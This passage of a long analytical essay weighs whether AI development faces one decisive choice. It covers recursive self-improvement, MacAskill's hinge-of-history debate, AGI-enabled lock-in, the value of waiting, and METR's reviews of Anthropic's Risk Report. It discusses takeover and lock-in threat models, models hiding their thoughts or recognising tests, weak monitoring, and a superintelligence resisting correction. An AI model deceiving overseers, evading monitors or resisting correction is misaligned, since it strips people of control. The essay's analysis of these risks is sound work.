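Anthropic also publishes a chart that grades how far it has automated its work. When Narayanan discussed the chart in September, the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. He quoted OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

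Whether self-improvement has begun depends on how it is defined. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google. It seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic but, as of October, not at Google. No company says it has removed people from AI development. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's role in AI development would grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement arrived, and so far they have been right.

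### What a single decision would leave out

If there is no single decision point, governments that prepare for one could put their safeguards in the wrong place. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would stop the training of more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones. If Narayanan is right that today's models are enough to transform the economy, people could obey the treaty and still lose their influence in the way Kulveit and his colleagues fear. A halt would give them more time to notice this loss, but they would need to monitor workplaces and ministries as well as data centres.

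Kapoor and Narayanan worry that belief in one decisive moment encourages governments to take emergency powers. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

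Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a warning about trying to restrict a technology. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own encryption program. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Limits on nuclear weapons were easier to enforce because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI has no such bottleneck and that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to go on adding restrictions, first on open models and then perhaps on research and researchers.

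They would rather spend the effort on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws in their systems, measures that work whether or not the attacker uses AI. They concede that the US government is bad at such patient, coordinated work, which is one reason emergency action looks tempting.

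This is a good argument about cyberattacks and crime, but it is much weaker against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. But research might show that the risk is real, or settle the matter too late. The proposed restrictions also differ in how extraordinary they are. Amodei's proposed law is precautionary but would go through Congress, whereas a president who seized control of the laboratories by decree would meet all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions.

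Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the two views can call for opposite policies. Encouraging open models would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. They advise governments to encourage open models cautiously for now and be ready to change course, which is sensible only if there would be enough warning to do so.

### Gradual change with thresholds

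Slow processes can have sudden results. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Gallopin and colleagues describe brittle societies that fail in much the same way.

Gradual disempowerment would probably have thresholds too. A general strike works while firms need workers, and an uprising can work while some soldiers might refuse to shoot. Even if firms and armies replace people one at a time, at some point a strike or uprising would fail that would have succeeded a year earlier.

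Amdahl's law suggests another threshold, inside the laboratories. If AI did half of the work of research instantly, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, at 98% 50 times and at 99% 100 times. Going from 98% to 99% would therefore add far more speed than automating the first half. Experiments and computing power would still limit research, so the real speedups would be smaller. But a laboratory could automate most of its work with modest results and then speed up a great deal once AI took over the rest. Google's steady progress up to October is weak evidence about what would happen at that stage.

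Narayanan accepts part of this. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task that anyone can clearly specify, and he thinks this bottleneck keeps them in control. But he says control could break down under "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop with no people in it. He would rather regulate that loop than the amount of computing power companies use. Although he is one of the best-known critics of the crossroads idea and doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, he wants a rule about almost the same decision as Kaplan.

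Such a rule doesn't need a sharp boundary in nature. People get drunk by degrees, and the law still limits how much alcohol drivers can have in their blood. But legislators chose that limit after studying many accidents. For self-improving AI, they would have to choose a limit before the first serious accident, and companies below it could truthfully say that nothing had gone wrong yet.

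## Is this period more decisive than any other?

Kaplan expects people to face an extremely high-stakes choice before 2030, while Narayanan expects decades of ordinary choices. Their disagreement rests on a larger one about whether people alive now can affect the distant future much more than other generations can.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought that if people act wisely for the next few centuries, humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that if there is no other intelligent life, this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill points out that Parfit's books assert the claim without arguing for it, and sets out to test it.

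### The time of perils

One reason to agree with Parfit comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined many planets on which a species becomes intelligent, discovers science and almost at once gains the power to destroy itself. Some species limit what they do and survive this "time of perils", and others die out. The philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six and attributed almost two-thirds of that risk to misaligned AI.

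As MacAskill explains, a high-risk period is decisive only if people can reduce the risk and the risk later falls. If the danger will be greater in 2300, then 2300 may matter more than now. If the risk never falls, humanity probably has no long future to protect.

The philosopher David Thorstad turned this last point into a challenge in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

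*v* × (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If Ord's one-in-six risk applied to every century, the expected value of the future would be five centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to six. The gain would be one century whatever the risk per century, so believing that extinction is more likely would give someone no additional reason to work on preventing it this century.

If the risk drops to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one, surviving this century gives civilization an expected 10,000 more centuries, and removing a one-in-six risk now gains about 1,667 of them. Nearly all of that gain comes from assuming that the danger will soon almost disappear. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for assuming this, including that people will become wiser or settle other planets. MacAskill also doubts that settling other planets would help much, since a hostile superintelligence could attack two planets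 almost as easily as one.

People who expect superintelligence can also argue that the time of perils will end because an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from everything else. But then the time of perils ends only if AI turns out to be that powerful, and the argument from danger becomes mostly an argument about AI. MacAskill treats such an argument separately as the "value lock-in" view, and associates it with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On this view, whoever controls the first superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, decides what happens in the accessible universe from then on.

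### What counts as influence

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good someone could do then by using a given amount of money or effort directly instead of investing it.

On this definition, influence depends partly on what people know, but not on what they actually do. A hunter-gatherer whose choice happened to shape all later history lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because nobody could have known what to choose. Someone in 1910 who foresaw Hitler's career and could have talked him out of politics was very influential, even if they never tried.

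MacAskill chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. At a 5% real return, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the future could last for billions of years, waiting two centuries loses hardly any of it, so saving looks better unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

MacAskill tests a bolder claim than Parfit's, which was about the next few centuries. He asks whether people alive today are among the most influential, perhaps the top million, of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

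### Starting from one in a hundred million

His first argument is that this claim starts out extremely unlikely. A Scot who knows nothing about how funny they are should put their chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million. By the same reasoning, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, a person's chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people, and the chance falls to one in a million trillion.

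Only strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, or prior. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a factor of about 11 million. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". In 2020, the case for a decisive AI transition consisted of informal arguments, which MacAskill thinks could not provide a factor anywhere near 11 million.

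MacAskill thinks the belief that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy" in the way that a supposedly shuffled pack of cards in perfect order would be. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a chance of only about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet people rightly believe the order they see. If the cards came out in perfect order, though, they would suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack. Bad reasoning would explain the hinge belief just as easily, because the events of one's own time always seem large. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that the chance to unify the country was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

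MacAskill gave numbers in an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Suppose people in the most influential century would certainly see signs of it, and people in 1% of other centuries would see equally convincing signs. Seeing the signs then gives a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000. Overall, he thought the chance that this is the most influential century was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range "very made-up". In the later version, MacAskill doesn't say how likely he thinks the claim is, which Ben Snodin complains about in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*.

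### Three objections to the prior

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's claim differs from Parfit's. MacAskill's claim includes the assumption that humanity will last long enough to fill the galaxy. Anyone who knew the claim was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, but Parfit considered the period decisive because of the danger of extinction.

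Mogensen suggests saying only that the future is astronomically large on average, which allows that it may be very short. Let *N* be the number of living and future people, in millions. If *N* were known, the chance of being in the top million would be 1/*N*. Since it isn't, the right prior is the average of 1/*N* over the possibilities, not 1 divided by the average *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when Mogensen wrote are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion more will follow. Dividing 1 by the average *N* gives about one in a million trillion. Averaging 1/*N* gives about 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, which is some ten trillion times higher.

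Mogensen's correction is mathematically right, but nearly all of the probability it adds comes from the case in which humanity ends soon. Parfit also believed that if humanity survives, people living around now will have shaped trillions of later lives. The correction leaves the prior probability of that claim as low as before.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has an answer that does cover this case. He thinks it is surprising that we live so early, but not that an early time should be influential. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion, yet we apparently are. About a tenth of those 100 billion people are alive today, so if the hinge of history comes in that early period, living at the hinge is only about ten times as surprising as living early.

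Early times may also matter for ordinary reasons. A single disaster could wipe out a small population on one planet, but not colonies around distant stars. Shlegeris therefore treats the low prior mainly as a reason to doubt that the future will be so large, or even to suspect that we live in a simulation. He adds that the prior conflicts with the advice to save. If money invested today could do vastly more good in the far future, people alive today would have exceptional power simply because they came early, which is extremely unlikely under the same prior.

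Ord rejected the prior altogether in a reply to the 2019 essay. Extinction or a permanent dictatorship can happen only once, so he thinks earlier centuries should get more of the probability. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives something that has not happened in *n* periods a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one, if nothing else is known about it. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of roughly 1 in 2,000. But about a twentieth of everyone who ever lived is alive now, so if the periods contain equal numbers of people instead of years, the chance is about 1 in 20.

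MacAskill answered that, by this rule, the first human should have seen a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. The result also depends on whether the count starts with the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for things like strength, where later people can still break an early record.

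Starting points this different call for very different amounts of evidence:

| Starting point | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a trillion trillion people to come | 1 in a million trillion | About 10¹⁷ |
| MacAskill, a hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | About 11 million |
| Mogensen, a 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | About 8,600 |
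| Ord, counting people | 1 in 20 | About 2 |

The rows describe more than one claim. Ord's figure is the chance that a pivotal event happens in the coming century, whether or not people can influence it. But for extinction and takeover by AI, Ord's approach seems closer to right, because each can happen only once. MacAskill's prior would make either almost impossible this century before anyone had looked at the technology, and it is strange to judge what AI can do from the number of future people.

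### Knowing more than people did in 1600

MacAskill's other argument is that people's influence over the distant future has been rising, so it will probably keep rising. He thinks a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future should have left their money to us. They probably believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They had never heard of most threats to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them. They also accepted slavery and torture. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter. If knowledge grows as much by 2300 as it has since 1600, people then will use the same resources better than we would.

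Mogensen finds the definition of influence too unclear to support this. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, which doesn't add to a period's influence, but seems to count lasting changes to a society's values as direct spending. The reason for this distinction is unclear, and drawing it differently could change which centuries rank as most influential.

Even if direct spending has become steadily more effective, it doesn't follow that people should save. Suppose a dollar did 1 unit of good in 1900 whether someone spent or saved it, and does 10 units today either way. Spending has become ten times as effective, but saving is still no better than spending. An altruist needs to compare spending with saving in the same period, and MacAskill only compares direct spending across periods.

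More knowledge also helps only while there is something left to decide. A historian in 2400 may know exactly what people should have done about AI in 2027, but if the results were permanent, it will be too late to use that knowledge.

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Civilization still occupies one planet, where one person can reach almost everyone else within seconds. It is also growing at a rate that cannot last. If the world economy grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10¹⁹ times today's output. Fast growth matters because a society that invents quickly is more likely to come across the few inventions that settle its future.

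He concludes that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time comes during such rapid growth should also see at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Spreading that 10% evenly over those hundred centuries gives our own century only 0.1%, the bottom of his 2019 range. Justifying a much higher figure takes evidence specific to this century, and AI is the obvious candidate.

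By 2025, MacAskill was treating AI that way. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse expect a rapid series of consequential decisions that will be hard to reverse, and urge people to prepare for them immediately. In 2020 he had thought altruists should generally leave their resources to wiser successors. The 2025 paper considers a similar idea, leaving the hard problems to more capable AI systems, but argues that some problems will arrive too early for this to work. The two positions are compatible, because people can have good reasons to act now without being the most influential people who will ever live. But the emphasis has changed a lot, and the later paper's argument doesn't depend on comparing this century with every other.

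### What the doubling time shows

The best-known evidence that AI makes this period special is a graph from METR. It shows each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. If the best public models started from 27 hours in November 2026 and kept to this pace, their time horizon would reach seven weeks a year later and about 16 months by late 2028, well inside Kaplan's window.

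The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such errors are quite possible for the longest tasks, because when METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours.

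The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, not someone who already knows the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI's and Google's staff use AI. For the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's rate of growth, a 33-fold gap is a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so AI's performance on real work may be improving more slowly, not just following the same trend with a delay.

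AI models' judgement is also improving, but from a lower level. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

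METR's separate study of Anthropic bears more directly on recursive self-improvement. METR estimates that progress there has doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it had to withhold was open to several interpretations.

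Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. For that to happen, better models have to supply more research labour, the labour has to produce more research even if computing power stays the same, and the research has to produce still better models. Davidson is now much more confident that better models will supply the labour. He is less sure that the labour will produce more research, because laboratories could still run short of computing power for experiments.

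These measurements show that machines are getting better at certain work, which makes it more likely that a critical technology will arrive soon. They don't measure influence, since they can't show that the technology's effects will last for thousands of years or that a person acting now could change them.

Suppose progress this fast were certain if AI is about to settle the long-term future, and had a one-in-five chance otherwise. Seeing it would then multiply the odds by five, raising MacAskill's 2019 range from 0.1–1% to about 0.5–5%. One in five may be too low, because Kapoor and Narayanan expect capabilities to improve quickly but still think AI is a normal technology. The doubling time is good evidence about when people may face a decision, but much weaker evidence about how long that decision's effects will last.

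Rapid progress can reduce the influence of people who are trying to help. MacAskill points out that long-term plans work best when the world is stable. A safety method developed for today's models may be useless for those of 2028. But researchers in 2028 will have better systems to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023 but could achieve a lot now, which implies that influence over AI has risen in three years. If people eventually lose control of AI, their influence may well keep rising until shortly before that point and then fall to almost nothing.

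### Unusually influential, or the most influential ever

A period can be far more influential than most without being the most influential of all. MacAskill thinks the distinction matters because an altruist who expects a more influential time later should save money for it. He also argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky can't make only the weaker claim, because if the first superintelligence decides the whole future, the time when people build it is the most important there will ever be. In his view, anyone who finds that hard to believe should doubt their account of superintelligence.

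This is a fair point about their theory, but most decisions about AI don't depend on it. Donors can put money aside for 2300, but a government can't wait until then to regulate the AI of 2027, so it only needs to know whether the benefits of acting now outweigh the drawbacks.

The argument for stopping before superintelligence requires a possible outcome that is terrible, permanent and still preventable. If a different technology poses an even greater threat in 500 years, preventing extinction now will still have been worthwhile. If a halt succeeds, the most decisive moment will probably come later, when people decide whether to end it.

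Plan A, which leaves the irreversible decision to 2040, relies on something like MacAskill's argument from growing knowledge, applied to a decade instead of centuries. Its supporters have to assume that the late 2020s are influential enough to justify a treaty, and they are trying to make 2040 even more influential. Amodei's shorter slowdown needs weaker assumptions, since it makes sense if the next few years are unusually dangerous and extra time makes them safer, whatever happens in later centuries.

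Bostrom's case for building superintelligence soon doesn't depend on his earlier claim that it is probably the last challenge humanity will ever face. His calculation counts only people alive today, who would gain just as much from a longer life even if some future century mattered more. The argument for building it before rivals do does depend on AI being unusually influential, since there is little reason to risk extinction for a lead that competitors could erase in a few years.

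Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI makes this period unusually important, as electricity did in its time. Their position only requires rejecting the stronger claim that one decision made during this period will settle the rest of history. Most of the available evidence shows only that the present is unusual, so it does little to resolve their disagreement with Kaplan.

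## Which choices could be undone, and what waiting would teach

A decision about AI can settle the distant future only if its effects last, and the effects of most decisions don't. The first emperor of China expected his dynasty to reign for ten thousand generations, but it fell after 15 years. People who doubt that anyone can steer the distant future say that the effects of decisions like his "wash out". They usually make an exception for human extinction because it is irreversible.

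In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. Even if none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe, which leaves at most a 25% chance that it stays empty. A misaligned AI that took over would probably also build a civilization. Anyone who thinks such a takeover would be bad for the distant future must believe that the AI's civilization would be worse than ours. MacAskill asks why someone who can judge that couldn't also compare a world dominated by America with one dominated by China.

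Life that evolves a hundred million years from now makes no difference to people killed in this century. But MacAskill is right that outcomes other than extinction could also last, if AI makes political arrangements much more durable than they have been.

### How AI could make an arrangement last

Regimes have ended because rulers died, heirs wanted something different, subjects rebelled, or outsiders invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes. They think it would be technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly and to run institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

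In MacAskill's example of how this might work, one country dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult this AGI in disputes. It keeps copies of the AGI's weights in several places. An AGI that keeps learning might drift from its original goal, so the country regularly reloads the original version to check the current one. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

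Keeping several copies makes the constitution much more likely to survive. If disasters have a 1% chance of destroying a copy in any century, a single copy has practically no chance of lasting a million years. Suppose instead that there are five copies in different places, and the AGI replaces any lost ones at the end of each century. The constitution would be lost only if disasters destroyed all five in the same century, which has a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Over a million years, the risk adds up to about one in a million. This assumes that the disasters are unrelated. A war could destroy all five copies at once, so the plan works much better for a ruler with no rivals left.

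Interpretation is a harder problem. Within four years of signing the Constitution, Madison and Hamilton were arguing about whether it allowed a national bank. Copies of one AGI would presumably agree with each other, but might settle on a reading that nobody intended, with no one able to correct them. The plan also works only if the AGI reliably does what its makers want. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares think, people couldn't lock in a constitution this way, though a misaligned AI might lock in its own goals.

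Rulers could also avoid dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind or training an AGI to imitate him, and then filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Other rulers might design citizens who sincerely supported them, and so wouldn't need to watch or punish anyone. Even in a democracy, well-meaning parents might stop moral progress by designing their children to share their values. This could happen if morality improves the way the physicist Max Planck suggested science does, largely because older scientists die and younger ones take their place.

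New inventions have often upset old regimes, but eventually there may be little left to invent. Rivals might stop being a threat because one country dominates all the others, or because defence becomes so much easier than attack that conquest becomes impossible. MacAskill thinks defence might be that easy between star systems, in which case the first groups to reach them could keep them indefinitely. A few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

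Many things have to go right for an arrangement to last this long. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the blog's case for the importance of this century, and calls the blog's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more careful, but it mostly shows what would be possible rather than what anyone would do.

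MacAskill answers that people in power have tried to entrench their views throughout history. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Mary's attempt failed mainly because she died without children after five years on the throne. Such failures are weak evidence that the effects of future attempts will also fade, because AI could remove the reason for the failure.

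### Ten years at a time

Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that a world government might first secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A decision could therefore become irreversible in practice well before anyone can make an arrangement permanent.

A regime with a 10% chance of falling in each decade has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If instead its chance of falling is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the following forty, and so on, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. The first decade is equally dangerous in both cases, so the regime's long-term survival depends on whether it can use each period of safety to make the next one longer and safer.

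This example also shows why it is hard to say when lock-in happens. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it as an event after which the long-run future of some feature of the world is much less uncertain. MacAskill prefers this to defining lock-in as a state nobody can leave, because a dictator might be able to step down but never want to. But no sharp line separates lock-in of this kind from strong path dependence.

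MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the distant future could be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and others could reasonably give a very different number. It implies that about two-thirds of the variance will remain in 2100, far more than if one decision settled everything.

### What waiting is worth

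If people can't undo a choice, it may be better to wait even when acting now beats never acting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions about developing a natural area. Someone who preserves a forest this year can still cut it down next year, but not the other way round. If people might learn in the meantime how much they value the forest, preserving it has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. In the same year the French economist Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results hold even if the people deciding don't dislike risk.

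Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence would be safe, and that a future with safe superintelligence is worth 100, a future without superintelligence 50, and a catastrophe 0. Building now then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80, compared with 50 for never building. Someone who compares only these two options will build.

Now suppose that ten years of research would show for certain whether it was safe, and that the delay would reduce the value of a good outcome from 100 to 95. People would build if the answer was yes and otherwise stay as they were. Waiting is worth

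0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86.

The average loss from the delay is 4, because there is an 80% chance of losing 5. But it replaces a 20% chance of catastrophe with a 20% chance of carrying on without superintelligence, which is worth 10.

This result depends on what people learn:

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 80 |
| Never build | 50 |
| Wait, and learn for certain whether it is safe | 86 |
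| Wait, and detect the danger half the time if it is unsafe | 81 |
| The same, but with a 10% chance of a false alarm if it is safe | 77.4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and then build | 76 |

If people learn nothing from research, waiting is worse than building now. If there are no false alarms, waiting is worthwhile only when researchers have more than a 40% chance of detecting the danger. False alarms do a lot of harm in this example because they make people give up a safe superintelligence permanently. In reality, people could test it again.

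The choice also depends on how much value is lost by waiting. If waiting took 20 off the value of a good outcome instead of 5, even perfect information wouldn't justify it, since waiting would be worth only 74. This is roughly Bostrom's reason for hurrying.

Waiting can also be irreversible. Even if research would reveal everything, building now is better if the chance that people who wait never get another opportunity to build is more than about 17%. Grace and wolajacy would estimate this chance very differently, because they disagree about whether AI development would restart after a pause. A rival might also build while others wait. Suppose the rival's system is just as likely to be unsafe, and a future under it is worth 70 if all goes well. A country should then wait only if the chance that the rival builds in the meantime is below 20%.

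The example assumes that people can learn about superintelligence without building it. If they can learn only by building increasingly powerful systems, they would learn little from a complete halt. They would learn more by pacing development, as long as they could undo each step.

### Knowing too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

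*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) explains that Collingridge's dilemma is one reason regulation falls behind technology. Regulators need to anticipate harm, which is hardest for the technologies that change the most. Developers also know more about their products than regulators do, pay much higher salaries, and can lobby to keep rules that benefit them.

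People sometimes escape the dilemma. Clarke and Whittlestone mention a series of deaths from unregulated power lines in New York in the late 19th century. The city responded by cutting down overhead wires and forcing companies to run their lines underground. CFCs, the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, were a harder case. Chemists developed them in 1928, but nobody realised until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them 13 years later, by which time much of the world depended on them. The agreement was possible partly because few companies made CFCs and those companies could develop substitutes. The ozone hole over Antarctica will probably not close until the 2060s.

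In both cases the harm was a warning that people could survive, but harm from a misaligned superintelligence might not be. Collingridge thought better forecasting would never solve the problem, and recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct easily. This is good advice for ordinary AI products, but it is hard to apply to a system that could resist correction.

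### What anyone can know now

Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the necessary evidence will not arrive in time. In an October essay in TIME, he gave a 50% chance that everyone dies, and explained that this rough figure reflects how many of the most basic disagreements about AI remain open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He therefore wants AI development to pause now.

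According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the essay, Irving says an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking computers, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents. He adds that companies deliberately train for very similar skills. Researchers can measure most such skills fairly directly, but it is much harder to find out whether an AI would use them to harm people, especially if it hides its thoughts well.

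Irving argues that nobody will settle these disagreements in time if development continues, with researchers studying each generation of models while companies build the next. A pause would give the researchers time to catch up, though it is unclear how far they would get. Irving told Tom Reed, on an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in June, that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a pause has the same weakness as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, because researchers could study only the weaker models.

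Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses in detail what the company's current models might do. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It assesses threats that people could reverse separately from those they couldn't. It also admits that its models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is helpful only if Claude is trustworthy. The rating for misalignment has risen from "very low" to "low" since Anthropic's previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

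In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

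The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts of it, but did neither. The most important finding is that METR thought the risk was low because the model was too weak to do much harm. Evidence of one model's weakness doesn't apply to a stronger model, so this reason will stop holding as AI improves. METR also doubted Anthropic's methods, which casts doubt on how likely researchers are to detect the danger, and the result of the worked example depends on that likelihood.

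Companies can also take a long time to notice that something has gone wrong. As ai.rud.is points out, the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models from 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

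That review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covers. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have roughly doubled in that time. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would have ended before anyone outside the company published a judgement on whether a threshold had been crossed.

It may still be possible to get this evidence. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to talk mainly about verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify. She would rather have investigators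 form hypotheses about risk, look for many ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can.

Publishing safety methods and evidence would help people learn faster. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so they rely on each other's public reports, which often lack the detail needed to copy a safety method. Outside scientists, who gain much less than company staff from moving quickly, could also check the evaluators' reasoning. That level of openness is still far off, as METR's November study of Anthropic came out without most of its best evidence. If companies kept such evidence secret during a pause, people would learn worryingly little from waiting.

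### Keeping choices open

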